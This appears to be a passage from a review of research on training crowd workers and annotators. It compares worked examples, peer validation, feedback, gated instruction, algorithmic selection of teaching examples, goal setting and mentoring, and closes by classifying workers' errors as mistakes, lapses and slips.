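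Novices usually learn more from studying worked examples than from solving the same problems themselves. Educational psychologists call this the worked-example effect, and Sweller and Cooper demonstrated it for algebra in 1985. The usual explanation is that solving a problem takes up working memory that novices need for learning. Someone attempting the *Blade Runner* question for the first time has to keep track of the question, the results so far and several possible next searches, which leaves little attention for the general lesson. That lesson is to split the question into linked searches and check that the last result answers it. Someone who reads the solution can concentrate on the lesson. If an attempt fails, the learner has also practised a method that doesn't work.

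The advantage of worked examples shrinks as learners gain experience and can reverse, which is called the expertise-reversal effect. An experienced searcher already knows the steps above, so reading them takes time and teaches nothing new, while solving a new problem gives practice in choosing steps. Doroudi and colleagues cite an exception, a 2013 study of reasoning about legal cases in which both novices and advanced students learned more from examples. They suggest that the same may hold for web search, which also has no fixed procedure.

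Both effects depend on experience with the task itself. Suppose an AI developer hires a chemist to score answers against a rubric (a written list of criteria). The chemist may know the chemistry well but never have scored anything this way. The theory predicts that examples of scored answers would help the chemist and that worked chemistry problems would not.

In the research that Doroudi and colleagues review, the best author for an example also depended on the later task. Novices learned more from other novices than from experts when tested on the same task they had trained on, but expert examples worked better when the later problems shared only some features with the examples. Because their own search questions differed a lot from one another, Doroudi and colleagues expected expert examples to work better.

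### Five kinds of training for the same searches

In their first experiment, Doroudi and colleagues assigned 1,872 Mechanical Turk workers in rotation to five groups. All groups received instructions and faced the same five test questions in random order. They had to write down each step they took, the pages they visited and any failed attempts. Four of the groups first trained on two other questions:

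- The practice group solved them without knowing that they were training.
- The gold-question group solved them and then saw the correct answer with an expert's solution.
- The example group only read the expert's solutions and could not move on for 30 seconds.
- The peer-validation group checked another worker's solution to each question and answered questions about its quality.

The researchers chose two training questions after a pilot in which some workers thought it unreasonable to have to read three examples before starting.

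| | Accuracy per test question | Minutes per test question | Average training pay | Answered at least one test question | Finished all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.48 | 8.3 | $0.00 | 53% | 38% |
| Practice | 0.54 | 6.7 | $2.43 | 25% | 19% |
| Gold questions | 0.51 | 6.7 | $2.44 | 26% | 19% |
| Worked examples | 0.61 | 9.6 | $0.20 | 52% | 39% |
| Peer validation | 0.55 | 9.5 | $1.00 | 44% | 29% |

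The example group's lead over the untrained group was statistically significant both for individual answers and for the average scores of workers who finished. The validation group's lead was significant only for individual answers. That test treats every answer as independent, but the researchers acknowledge that answers from the same worker are not. The practice and gold-question groups did not differ significantly from the untrained group on either measure. The example and validation groups did not differ significantly from each other.

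Accuracy in the peer validation and practice groups differed by only one percentage point, so these results do not show that validation teaches more than practice. The effect of practice probably missed statistical significance because so many people in that group had left. In the practice group, 93 people answered at least one test question, compared with 162 in the validation group.

Dropout may also have inflated the results of the practice and gold-question groups, since only a quarter of their workers reached the test. It is less likely to explain the success of worked examples, because the example group kept almost the same share of its workers as the untrained group.

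Among workers who finished, reading examples raised average accuracy from 0.50 to 0.61, a gain of 0.42 of the untrained group's standard deviation. This is modest by classroom standards, but the training consisted of reading two solutions. It was also the cheapest training, since workers earned 10 cents for reading an example, compared with 50 cents for validating a solution and between 50 cents and $1.50 for solving a question, depending on the answer and how fully the worker described the search.

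The time savings are less robust. Workers in the example group who finished took about 50 minutes in total, compared with 55 in the practice group. But they spent almost three minutes longer on each test question, so about two more questions would have erased the difference. The 20 cents also excludes the cost of having someone who can solve the task write the examples.

### What gold questions taught

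Workers trained with gold questions, which in principle combine practice with worked examples, had the lowest accuracy of the four trained groups. Their accuracy also varied widely between questions. They did best of all five groups on the easiest question, with 84% correct, and worst on another, with 26% correct compared with 43% for untrained workers.

The difference seems to come from workers' tendency to stop at an intermediate result. On one training question, they often answered with the title of a Jorge Luis Borges story, which was only one part of the solution. Workers who made this mistake and then saw the correct answer could tell at once what had gone wrong.

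Doroudi and colleagues report what share of the wrong answers were intermediate results. Multiplying those shares by the error rates gives percentages of all answers, for the four test questions on which the researchers identified such results:

| | Intermediate results: no training | Gold questions | Worked examples | Other wrong answers: no training | Gold questions | Worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
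| Question A | 20% | 5% | 14% | 13% | 11% | 9% |
| Question C | 16% | 10% | 12% | 34% | 28% | 16% |
| Question D | 17% | 12% | 16% | 30% | 29% | 19% |
| Question E | 28% | 12% | 14% | 43% | 63% | 44% |

Gold questions roughly halved the intermediate-answer error, from an average of 20% of answers to 10%. Other mistakes did not become less common overall, and on question E they increased so much that accuracy fell. Worked examples had less effect on the intermediate-answer error but reduced other mistakes from 30% to 22% on average. This fits the researchers' explanation that workers in the gold-question group looked at where they had gone wrong and did not study how the expert had searched, much as students with a marked assignment may check only the questions they missed. The remaining test question, B, had no common intermediate answer, so gold questions could not help in this way.

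That alone would not make the group worse than untrained workers on question B, which asked for the three-word name of a freeway. A search would turn up many such names. Doroudi and colleagues suggest that workers who got the training questions right concluded that they were doing well enough, and then submitted the first plausible name they found. The gold-question group did spend less time on each test question than the untrained group, but so did the practice group, which received no feedback. The researchers proposed these explanations after seeing the results and did not measure workers' strategies directly.

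Workers in the example group had to keep each expert solution open for 30 seconds and earned money for reading it, while workers in the gold-question group, who saw the solution after attempting the problem, could skip it and got no extra pay. The experiment therefore doesn't show that attempting a problem first makes an example less useful. Doroudi and colleagues suggest asking workers how the expert's approach compared with their own, which would make them read the solution, but they did not test this.

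### Choosing which workers' solutions to show

Peer validation needs no expert and also produces checks on real work, so Doroudi and colleagues tried to find out which solutions taught validators the most. From the 28 solutions that workers had validated in the first experiment, they removed the longest as an outlier. Its length came from web addresses, and the workers who validated it went on to do worst. For the rest, they tested whether features such as the author's working time or the validators' judgements predicted how well the validators did later. Only the length of the written strategy predicted later performance, with a correlation of 0.46. Whether the solution reached the correct answer made no clear difference.

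If that result is reliable, a requester who doesn't know the right answers could still choose training material by counting characters. But with only 27 solutions, a correlation of 0.46 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.7. Length may also matter only because workers who explain carefully write more. If a requester rewarded length, workers would soon write longer solutions without explaining more.

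In the second experiment, the filtered group validated a solution under 800 characters and then one of at least 800. This order had looked best in the earlier data, and it meant that workers still checked short solutions. Two other groups repeated the worked-example and unfiltered-validation training with new workers.

| | Started | Finished all five test questions | Accuracy per test question |
|---|---|---|---|
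| Worked examples | 310 | 33% | 0.59 |
| Unfiltered validation | 330 | 29% | 0.57 |
| Filtered validation | 314 | 28% | 0.59 |

None of the differences between these groups was significant. Filtered solutions and expert examples led to matching scores, but they may not teach equally well. Individual scores varied so widely among workers who finished that a true difference of about seven percentage points in either direction would not be surprising. The gap between worked examples and unfiltered validation also narrowed from six points in the first experiment to two in the second. The second experiment had no untrained group, so its results can't be used to measure how much any of the training helped. Comparing its scores with the earlier 0.48 is risky because fewer workers in the example group finished this time, which suggests that the pool of workers had changed.

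In their abstract, Doroudi and colleagues make the stronger claim that validating other workers' solutions can be even more effective than studying expert examples. The claim rests on 34 workers in the filtered group who happened to receive a first solution of 500 to 800 characters and a second of at least 1,000. They answered 69% of the test questions correctly, which was significantly higher than the score for workers who validated unfiltered solutions, but not significantly higher than the score for those who studied expert examples.

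The researchers looked at these workers because too few people in the first experiment had seen two long solutions. Workers saw randomly assigned solutions, so the 34 did not select themselves at the outset. But the researchers picked the group after the experiment and had not set the limits of 500 and 1,000 characters beforehand. Suppose that 34 workers all finish, their scores have a standard deviation of 0.25, and their training has no special effect. The group's average will typically differ from the true value by about 0.04. Someone who looks at ten groups of this size and reports the best one should expect its average to be about 0.07 too high, enough to turn 0.59 into 0.66 by chance. The usual corrections for multiple tests cover the tests that researchers report, not the other groups they might have chosen.

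If the 34 workers scored 0.69 and the whole filtered group 0.59, the rest must have scored about 0.56, assuming that each worker answered a similar number of questions. That is no better than unfiltered validation, which is another reason for caution. Longer solutions may also have driven away less patient workers before the test. A new experiment could settle the matter by assigning some workers to medium and long solutions from the start and comparing everyone assigned to each kind of training.

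In a follow-up with a different task, workers wrote reviews comparing pairs of similar products. Doroudi, Kamar and Brunskill (2019), in *Not Everyone Writes Good Examples but Good Examples Can Come from Anywhere*, found that showing workers one or two randomly chosen peer examples did not significantly improve their later reviews. Examples of sufficiently high quality did, when the later task was similar to the one in the example. Some good examples helped more than others, so the highest-scoring reviews are not necessarily the best ones to show workers.

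Random peer solutions helped in the search experiment but did not clearly help in the review experiment. The search workers had to answer questions about each solution, which may have made them read it more closely. The tasks also differed, in that workers can follow the steps of a search even when it ends in the wrong answer, while a mediocre product review may contain little worth copying.

### Reviewing, practising and judging one's own work

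According to Doroudi and colleagues, the earlier *Reviewing versus doing* (Zhu, Dow and colleagues, 2014) found that workers improved more by reviewing other people's work than by doing more tasks themselves. Those tasks were subjective and creative, such as brainstorming. In the search experiment, where every question had a correct answer, the two kinds of training led to nearly the same accuracy, but validation cost less than half as much and fewer workers dropped out. Talking to other workers seems to teach less. *Working in Pairs* (2018) reports that discussing a task with a peer improved the work at hand but had little effect on what people later did alone.

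Workers can also assess their own work. Dow, Kulkarni and colleagues (2012), in *Shepherding the Crowd Yields Better Work*, asked Mechanical Turk workers to review six products they owned, for $1.50 in total. One group wrote the reviews without feedback. A self-assessment group scored each of their reviews against a rubric that asked, for example, whether the review compared the product with others. In the expert-feedback group, a member of the research team applied the same rubric and added comments while the worker wrote the next review. The researcher rated every review from 1 to 9 without knowing which group it came from.

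Both self-assessment and expert feedback appeared to help. Average ratings were 5.69 without feedback, 6.01 with expert feedback and 6.35 with self-assessment. The two assessed groups did significantly better than the group without feedback but did not differ significantly from each other. Ratings stayed flat without feedback, but rose by about 0.25 points per review with self-assessment and 0.10 with expert feedback, though the second increase was only borderline significant. However, the groups did not differ significantly in how many of the ten criteria their reviews met, or in the ratings that other crowd workers gave them.

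Selection is a serious problem in this comparison. The analysis includes only 20 of the 67 workers who entered the self-assessment group, compared with 49 of the 67 who received no feedback. Dow and colleagues excluded workers who had copied reviews from elsewhere, and others who took breaks or worked at times that prevented the researcher from assessing them promptly. They also excluded people who left before feedback could affect their work. This rule removed nobody from the group without feedback, so workers who gave up after one review could lower the average in that group but not in the others. Among self-assessors, 78% dropped out before completing all six reviews, against 61% of workers with expert feedback and 47% with none. Dow and colleagues acknowledge that assessment may have driven away poor performers as well as helping those who stayed. The rise in ratings from one review to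 the next is better evidence of learning than the difference in averages, although it too is based only on workers who stayed.

Self-assessment required little extra work, whereas the researcher spent about 60 hours rating the reviews. But self-assessors' scores were not a usable measure of quality. They averaged 7.9, compared with 6.1 from the researcher for the same reviews, and the two sets of ratings were only weakly related. Applying the rubric may still have helped workers notice what was missing from a review. The one clear advantage of expert feedback was that workers revised their reviews more often and more heavily.

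### Does reviewing teach the requester's standard?

New workers often don't know how much detail a requester wants or what will count as a good answer. Reviewing someone's work may show them, which would explain most of these results. Doroudi and colleagues suggest that validation helps partly because its questions act as a rubric. They interpret Dow and colleagues' results the same way, since self-assessors and workers with expert feedback saw the same criteria and made similar gains.

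Workers' own accounts support this. Those in the example group rated their training 4.1 out of 5 for helping them understand the task, but only 3.6 for helping them find answers and 3.3 for improving their general search ability. One worker said the examples showed how the requester wanted people to set out their thinking. Another, who had struggled to follow the solutions in the validation tasks, wanted to write something the next person could check easily. The example and validation groups also wrote longer descriptions of their searches than the other groups.

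Some of the evidence fits less well. All the workers in Dow and colleagues' study read the main points of the rubric and saw good and bad sample reviews before they started. If knowing the standard were enough, the group without feedback should have benefited too. Any benefit of self-assessment must have come from workers applying the criteria to their own work, or from weaker workers leaving. In the search experiment, the gold-question group saw the same expert solutions as the example group. Each solution was more than 1,200 characters long, but the gold-question group wrote about 470 characters per question, slightly fewer than untrained workers. They may not have read the solutions carefully.

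*Wielding Peer Effects in Online Production* (Horton and Zeckhauser, 2018) reports a more direct test, in which Mechanical Turk workers labeled the contents of images for pay. The first experiment confirmed that workers look for clues about what an employer expects. Those who saw a sample with nine labels produced 4.6 on average, compared with 2.6 for those who saw one with two. The longer sample also put people off. Fourteen workers who saw it produced no labels, compared with five who saw the shorter one.

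In another experiment, workers labelled an image, evaluated another worker's labels and then labelled a second image. Those who evaluated a worker who had produced 11 labels then produced about two more labels than those who evaluated a worker who had produced two. The published regression results imply that output rose from about 4.7 labels to 7.2 among workers who saw 11 labels, and from 4.8 to 5.0 among those who saw two. The workers may have been learning what the employer wanted or matching their peers. Horton and Zeckhauser (2016), in *The Causes of Peer Effects in Production*, an earlier version of the research, note that samples from the employer affected output in much the same way as peers' work.

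To separate the two explanations, Horton and Zeckhauser ran the experiment again and told workers to produce exactly two labels for each image. The instruction appeared at the start and again above both images. They looked at the 155 workers who had followed it on the first image. About 90% of those who evaluated a peer's work that had two labels followed the instruction again on the second image, compared with only about 70% of those who evaluated work that had 11. Nearly all the workers in the 11-label group who broke the instruction produced too many labels.

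These workers already knew the stated standard and had just met it, so reviewing must have done something besides teach it. Horton and Zeckhauser think that people compare their own effort with their peers' and feel that they should do a fair share. Workers may instead have concluded that the employer would welcome extra labels whatever the instructions said. Workers from India, who might have been less sure of the English instructions, showed no sign of reacting differently from the others, but this does little to rule out the second explanation. The experiment also measured the number of labels, not their accuracy. Even so, it shows a risk for any requester who uses peer review as training, including one who employs specialists. Reviewers can pick up a colleague's habits, such as writing overlong explanations, even when the instructions forbid them.

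Greater effort alone does not explain the search results either. The example and validation groups spent almost the same time on each test question, but their accuracy was 0.61 and 0.55 respectively, a difference that may be due to chance. The practice group was about as accurate as the validation group, although it spent almost three minutes less on each question.

Doroudi and colleagues propose further comparisons, such as showing long peer solutions as plain examples, without the validation questions, or asking workers to validate an expert's solution. A requester could also give one group careful solutions to search questions and another group equally careful solutions to an unrelated task, such as planning a holiday. Both groups would see how thorough the requester wants them to be, but only the first would see how to search. If the two groups improved equally, a requester might get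 the same benefit by stating the standard clearly, without paying for expert examples. If only the group with search solutions improved, the requester would need examples that cover the different strategies the task requires.

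## Feedback, entry tests and the choice of what to teach

Everyone sees the same worked example, but a requester can also correct each worker's answers or require workers to pass a test before doing paid work. Published papers rarely describe such training. *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (2019), a survey of papers that applied machine learning in social computing, found no information about annotator training in 63 of 74 papers. The survey counted only training in which annotators could get feedback or discuss the task, so it excluded even detailed written guides. Some of the 63 teams may have trained annotators without reporting it.

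### Feedback from an expert and from other workers

Mamykina, Smyth and colleagues, in *Learning from the Crowd* (2016), showed about 240 Mechanical Turk workers photographs of meals and asked which of four nutrients each ingredient contained: protein, fat, carbohydrate or fibre. Each worker did 20 meals. Nobody received feedback on the first five or the last five. On the ten in between, what workers saw after answering depended on their group:

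- The expert group saw a dietitian's answers next to their own, with an explanation.
- Two groups saw whether other workers had judged their answer correct, and why not if they had rejected it. One of these groups also saw how many of the five reviewers agreed.
- Two groups saw what other workers had answered. One saw only the most common answer, and the other saw how often people gave each answer.
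- The last group saw nothing.

Workers ticked 76% of the boxes correctly at the start. The table gives the change between the first five meals and the last five.

| Feedback | Change in percentage points | What the requester has to provide |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.6 | Nothing |
| Expert's answers and explanations | +7.5 | An expert to answer and explain each training question |
| Peers' majority verdict | −0.2 | Extra workers to review answers |
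| Peers' verdict with the vote count | −0.4 | Extra workers to review answers |
| Most common peer answer | +1.6 | Earlier workers' answers |
| All peer answers with their frequencies | +3.0 | Earlier workers' answers |

Expert feedback clearly worked, but part of the gain may come from workers remembering particular foods. Mamykina and colleagues chose the meals so that beans, cheese, avocado, nuts and corn each appeared before, during and after the training. On those five ingredients, the expert group improved by 11.1 points. Someone who has just read that beans contain carbohydrate can tick that box next time without knowing anything more about lentils. Remembering specific answers is still useful to a requester whose items repeat, but it would help less with questions like the *Blade Runner* one, where each question has a new answer and only the method carries over.

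The gain from seeing all the peer answers is less certain. A change that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time, or about 10% after allowing for the six groups the researchers tested. If the effect is real, it probably depends on the kind of mistake people made. Most workers left nutrients out. For avocado, only 8% of the earlier workers gave the right answer, fat and fibre, while 22% ticked only fibre and 13% ticked only fat. A worker who saw all these answers could combine the partial ones to get the right one.

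Mamykina and colleagues suggest that peer verdicts failed because they were often wrong. The majority verdict was correct 81% of the time overall, but only 63% for nuts. Wrong verdicts can't be the whole explanation, because the most common peer answer was also wrong for 33 of the 60 ingredients, and the workers who saw it did not get worse. Many workers gave the same intermediate result on Doroudi and colleagues' search questions, so showing everyone the popular answers there might well have spread the mistake.

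Workers' confidence did not indicate whether they had learned. The expert group and the group without feedback were more confident in their answers than the other four groups, but only the expert group had improved.

### Gated instruction

Liu, Soderland and colleagues (2016), in *Effective Crowd Annotation for Relation Extraction*, combined feedback with tests in a method they call gated instruction. Their workers labelled sentences to train software that finds facts in news articles, such as where a person was born or lives. The guidelines count only what a sentence states directly. If it says that a woman works in Paris, a worker who marks Paris as her home has made an error, even though she probably lives there. Workers went through three stages:

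1. In an interactive lesson, the worker reads the definition of a relation, such as nationality, and labels practice sentences that illustrate it. The software explains any mistake at once, and the worker cannot continue without correcting it. Later pages add further relations.
2. The worker answers five gold questions, which the researchers chose because people who have misunderstood the guidelines tend to get them wrong. The software shows the right answer after a mistake. Anyone who gets most of the five wrong has to leave.
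3. Paid work comes in batches of 20 questions. The second, fourth and eighth batches each include five gold questions, now without feedback. Workers must stop if their accuracy on the last ten gold questions falls below 80%.

Workers earned 50 cents per batch and a $1 bonus for finishing ten, so 200 questions paid $6.

Liu and colleagues reused sentences that another team had already sent to crowd workers. That team had included two gold questions in every 15 and taken a majority vote of five people. When Liu and colleagues checked 200 of the sentences by hand, precision (the share of the workers' labels that were correct) was 0.50 in the older data and 0.77 with gated instruction. Recall (the share of the stated facts that workers found) was 0.70 in the older data and 0.78 with gated instruction.

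These differences are large, but more than the lesson changed. The two sets of labels came from different workers at different times. The lesson also taught the exact guidelines that Liu and colleagues used to score both sets. For their standard training set, they kept only sentences on which two workers agreed, which may have raised its quality.

The better labels improved the finished software by less than the increase reported in the paper's abstract. The software's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.40 after training on 700,000 automatically labelled sentences. Adding 10,000 sentences with the older crowd labels raised it to 0.43, and adding the same sentences with the new labels raised it to 0.47. The score of 0.60 in the abstract came from adding 20,000 other sentences. Nobody had labelled those 20,000 in the ordinary way for comparison, so the difference between 0.43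 and 0.47 is the best measure of how much the better labels helped.

The lesson can recover its cost if it reduces the need for repeated labels. With a fixed budget, Liu and colleagues trained a better classifier using one label per sentence than using majority votes of three or more, because they could label more sentences.

### Teaching workers or removing them

Gated instruction may improve labels by teaching workers or by removing the weak ones, and Liu and colleagues' experiment does not separate the two effects. The pass marks give some idea of how much removing weak workers could improve labels. The table shows a worker's chance of passing each test, assuming gold questions are as hard as ordinary ones and the worker's accuracy is constant.

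| Worker's true accuracy | Passes the entry test (3 of 5) | Passes a later check (8 of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 5% |
| 70% | 84% | 38% |
| 80% | 94% | 68% |
| 90% | 99% | 93% |

The entry test passes half of the workers whose true accuracy is 50%. The later checks remove nearly all of them, along with about a third of the workers whose true accuracy is 80%. Screening this strict could produce much of the gain in precision even if the workers learned nothing.

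An experiment could separate the two effects by randomly assigning applicants to the lesson or to written guidelines, giving everyone the same tests, and letting them all do the paid work whatever their scores. If accuracy is 65% with written guidelines and 72% with the lesson, the lesson raises accuracy by 7 percentage points. The requester can then measure the effect of screening by recalculating accuracy without the people who failed the tests. If accuracy in the written-guidelines group rises from 65% to 74%, screening raises accuracy by 9 points among workers who did not take the lesson.

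A long lesson also makes impatient people leave, so it screens workers even without a pass mark. To control for this, the requester could give the second group an equally long lesson on an unrelated task, followed by the written guidelines, and pay both groups for finishing.

Other experiments suggest that both effects are real. Mamykina and colleagues compared workers with their own earlier answers and did not remove anyone for low scores, so their expert feedback must have taught people something. Hata and colleagues set a strict, visible threshold, which made many workers leave but did not make those who stayed noticeably more accurate. Neither result shows how much of the gain from gated instruction comes from teaching.

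With vetted specialists, much of the screening happens before training starts. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* gave candidates a screening task, then took the annotators through the guidelines and had them label a practice batch independently. An expert then gave feedback, mainly on systematic errors. If such a small, preselected group later improves, the cause is more likely to be teaching than annotators leaving.

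Gated instruction also needs questions with clear answers. Liu and colleagues recommend it particularly where there are clear criteria to teach. It would therefore suit a rubric for judging whether an answer cites a source better than one for judging whether an answer is insightful. If the guidelines are wrong, every worker who passes will have learned the same mistake.

### Choosing practice questions by algorithm

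In gated instruction, the requester chooses the practice questions. *Near-Optimally Teaching the Crowd to Classify* (Singla, Bogunovic and colleagues, 2014) presents an algorithm that chooses them for tasks in which workers sort images into two classes, such as butterflies and moths.

Their model assumes that a worker follows one rule at a time, for example that bright wings mean a butterfly. The worker labels an image and then sees the correct label. If the rule gave the right answer, the worker keeps it. If it did not, the worker switches at random to a rule, with better odds for rules that fit the images seen so far. After t images, the probability that the worker holds rule h is

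P_t(h) = P_0(h) × [product of L(h, x) over the images x that h gets wrong] / Z_t

where L(h, x) = 1 / (1 + e^(α|h(x)|))

Here P_0(h) is the probability that the worker starts with rule h, and |h(x)| is how confidently the rule classifies image x. The number α sets how strongly a contradiction lowers a rule's weight, and Z_t makes the probabilities add up to 1. With α = 2, the value in the experiments, misclassifying an image with confidence 1 multiplies a rule's weight by 0.12, while misclassifying it with confidence 0.1 multiplies the weight by 0.45. Earlier theories of teaching assumed that a single contradiction eliminates a rule, as happens in this model when α becomes very large.

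Suppose that workers are equally likely to start with any of three rules. The correct rule makes no errors, a colour rule (bright means butterfly) misclassifies 40% of the images, and a size rule (large means butterfly) misclassifies 30%. The expected error before teaching is (0 + 40 + 30) / 3, or about 23%. The teacher can show one of three moths:

| Image | Rules that get it wrong | Expected error afterwards |
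|---|---|---|
| Small, bright moth | Colour rule, with confidence 1 | 16% |
| Large, dull moth | Size rule, with confidence 1 | 21% |
| Large, bright moth | Both, with confidence 0.5 | 12% |

The large, bright moth is the best choice because it counts against both wrong rules. A greedy teacher shows it first, repeats the calculation for the remaining images, and continues until the expected error is low enough. Finding the smallest set of images that achieves this is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in every case, so the researchers' algorithm, STRICT, is greedy. Its scoring formula leaves out Z_t but would rank these three moths in the same order. With this formula, each image adds less the more images the teacher has already chosen, which allows a guarantee.

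To reach an expected error of at most ε, STRICT needs no more than

OPT(pε/2) × log(1/(pε))

images, where p is the probability that a worker starts with the correct rule, and OPT(e) is the smallest number of images with which any teacher could bring the error down to e. In the example, p is 1/3. For a target of 10%, the logarithm is about 3.4, so STRICT needs at most 3.4 times as many images as an ideal teacher would need to reach an error of 1.7%. The guarantee applies to learners who behave as the model assumes, and only an experiment can show whether it is useful for people.

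Singla and colleagues tested STRICT on Mechanical Turk with three tasks:

| Task | Workers | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Two invented insect species | 780 | 10 |
| Butterflies and moths | 300 | 10 |
| An endangered woodpecker and two similar species | 520 | 16 |

Some workers learned from images chosen by STRICT or one of two other methods, while others received no teaching. All then labelled new images without feedback. Workers taught with STRICT were significantly more accurate than untaught workers in all three tasks. Because the test images were new, memory for particular images cannot explain the gain.

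There is less evidence that the choice of images matters. Workers did better with images chosen by STRICT than with random ones in all three tasks, but the difference was borderline for the insects (p = 0.05) and not significant for the woodpeckers (p = 0.07). These tests compared only a few group averages, so they could easily have missed a real difference. A requester without the time to set up the algorithm could start by showing random images with correct labels. STRICT had a clearer advantage over the method that assumes people drop a rule after one contradiction, at least for the woodpeckers (p = 0.002).

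The set-up takes work because the algorithm requires a list of the rules workers might use and a record of which images each rule misclassifies. For the invented insects, the researchers could write the list of rules themselves. For the butterflies, they had 60 workers label 160 images and used software to infer the rule each worker seemed to follow. For the woodpeckers, they took 13 visible features, such as a red crown, and listed every rule that used one or two of them, which gave 339 rules including the correct one. They also removed the teaching images that the correct rule misclassified, so workers never saw its exceptions.

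Such a list would be much harder to write for a complex task, which has many possible strategies. If a worker uses a strategy that isn't on the list, the algorithm can't select questions to expose it. A requester can still apply the idea by hand to known mistakes. The *Blade Runner* question would correct people who rely on lists arranged by date of writing, but a question about an author whose works were published in the order they were written would not.

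### Teaching through the work itself

In simulations, STRICT tended to start with easy images and move on to harder ones. Lee, Klie and Gurevych (2022), in *Annotation Curricula to Implicitly Train Non-Expert Annotators*, propose the same order for the paid work itself, so that people learn as they work, without a separate lesson. This adds no training time, but the requester has to estimate each item's difficulty before anyone has labelled it. This order also makes progress harder to measure, unless the requester places gold questions of similar difficulty throughout the job.

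Requesters can also change the examples that workers see as they work. *DEXA* (2020) describes a system for people without medical training who mark phrases in reports of clinical trials, such as those that describe the treatment. The system retrieves examples from sentences that experts have already marked, instead of showing a few fixed examples in the instructions. Many requesters already have such sentences because they use them as gold questions. They must keep the examples separate from the gold questions, or workers will see the answers to their own tests. The examples may improve the labels only while workers can see them, so they are not necessarily training.

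### Setting goals

These methods help only if workers make an effort, and setting goals is an easy way to encourage it. *Motivating Novice Crowd Workers through Goal Setting* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2020) tested this with 659 Mechanical Turk workers, who compared photographs of two meals and chose the one with more of a given nutrient. Everyone took a 12-question test, completed four short lessons, could answer up to ten practice questions with feedback, and then took a second test. Most returned two days later and again after a week to answer 12 new questions each time.

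In six of the seven groups, either the worker or the requester set a goal before the lessons for the score on the second test, what to learn, or how many practice questions to do. Goals had no significant effect on improvement between the two tests or on accuracy two days or a week later. But if later scores varied about as much as those on the first test, the study could easily have missed a small true difference between two groups, such as half a question out of 12.

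The type of goal did affect how helpful workers found the lessons. Those with a learning goal found them more helpful than those with other goals did, but not significantly more than those with no goal. Markiewicz and colleagues found a similar gap between feeling and performance. Their annotators felt more competent, but agreement hardly changed.

Workers told by the requester to do at least nine practice questions did significantly more practice than any other group, but they did not learn significantly more. Across all groups, though, people who did at least five practice questions improved more than those who did fewer. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that workers with an assigned goal did the practice without much thought. The practice itself may also have had little effect, with keen workers both practising more and learning more from the lessons. A requester who looked only at the link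 between practice and improvement might make practice compulsory and gain little from it.

Learning goals seemed to help workers who said they liked learning new things. In that group, people given a learning goal by the requester improved more than people given a target score, but this advantage was gone two days later. The workers also answered the questions about their motives after the lessons, so the goals may have influenced their answers.

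Pay in this experiment did not depend on accuracy, and workers were not promised further work. Specialists who expect months of employment have more reason to take a goal seriously, so these results may underestimate how much goals can help them.

### Tips and mentors

Workers on Mechanical Turk usually earned a fixed price per task, so they had a reason to get faster. *Crowd Coach* (Chiang, Kasunic and Savage, 2018) presented a browser extension that let workers give each other tips of up to 100 characters and vote on them. In a field experiment, 90 newcomers each transcribed three audio clips of about 28 seconds. A third saw no tips, a third saw random tips and a third saw tips the system had selected using votes.

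Workers with the selected tips took about 30% less time than those without tips and 35% less than those with random tips. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.09). For a worker paid a fixed price, a 30% saving in time raises hourly pay by about 43%, and the requester gets the transcripts sooner.

The workers could see the tips throughout the experiment, so it does not show whether they would have stayed fast without them. All the workers in a group also saw the same tips for a given clip. The selected set may have contained one especially useful tip, and a new set of selected tips might not work as well.

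Chiang and colleagues then released the extension to 179 workers for about two weeks, and 96 of them wrote 363 tips. One of the most popular tips recommended a tool that highlights important words in a survey. Others were about particular requesters, and one of these was a reminder to read Stanford's surveys carefully. The system needed no experts and no effort from requesters, but requesters couldn't control what workers taught each other.

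Mentoring by an expert is much more expensive. For *Atelier* (2016), Suzuki, Salehi and colleagues recruited 22 beginners on Upwork, a freelance marketplace, to build an online shop for $300. Some worked alone, while others shared the fee with an experienced programmer who divided the project into stages, answered questions and reviewed the code. Another expert rated the finished shops without knowing which beginners had a mentor.

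The median rating was 6.0 out of 10 with a mentor and 5.5 without. With only 14 valid projects, this difference could easily be due to chance. Mentors spent 5.3 hours on average and earned roughly $30 an hour, so they took about half of the fee. The beginners still needed about 40 hours, much like those who worked alone.

Projects received better ratings when questions and feedback made up a larger share of the messages, but beginners who knew more may also have asked better questions. Mentors spent the most time with the people who built the weakest shops, probably because those people needed the most help. Suzuki and colleagues also tried to measure skill before and after the project, but had too few participants to tell whether a mentor had made anyone a better programmer.

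## Why a worker gets a single step wrong

Training corrects only the errors caused by not knowing how to do a task. A worker who knows how to answer the *Blade Runner* question may still forget a check or click the wrong button, and a careful worker may make a mistake because the instructions can be read two ways. Requesters need to know what caused an error before choosing a remedy.

### Mistakes, lapses and slips

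Psychologists who study human error compare what a person did with what the person planned to do. *Considering human aspects on strategies for designing and managing distributed human computation* (Ponciano, Brasileiro and colleagues, 2014) applies this idea to crowd work. It assumes that a worker first plans a sequence of actions that should complete the task and then carries it out.

| | What goes wrong | Example | Remedy |
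|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake | The plan is wrong | A worker looks for Dick's first published novel in a list arranged by date of writing | Training |
| Lapse | The worker forgets part of a good plan | A worker finds *Solar Lottery* but forgets to confirm its date in a second source | A checklist, or a form that asks for the second source |
| Slip | The worker carries out an action badly | A worker means to choose *Solar Lottery* from a menu but clicks the title below it | A second look before submitting |

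"Mistake" here means only an error that comes from a faulty plan, so training can help by giving the worker a better one. Lapses and slips happen to people who already know what to do, often because a familiar task no longer needs their full attention. The British safety regulator HSE advises that training cannot eliminate them but that better design can make them less likely. The Government of Western Australia's *Managing human reliability* makes a similar point, that managers who blame the individual tend to respond with training, discipline and reminders, whatever type of error has occurred.

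Workers can catch their own slips by rechecking their answers, because they know the right answer and can see that the screen shows something else. Rechecking rarely exposes a mistake, because the worker follows the same faulty plan and gets the same result.

A requester cannot tell from a wrong answer alone which type of error produced it. Workers who submitted an intermediate result in Doroudi and colleagues' experiment may have thought it was the final answer, forgotten the last search or pasted the wrong title. A written record of the worker's steps helps distinguish these errors. Without one, the requester can check whether the error repeats, since a mistake tends to recur on every similar item, while lapses and slips are more scattered and become more common when people are tired.

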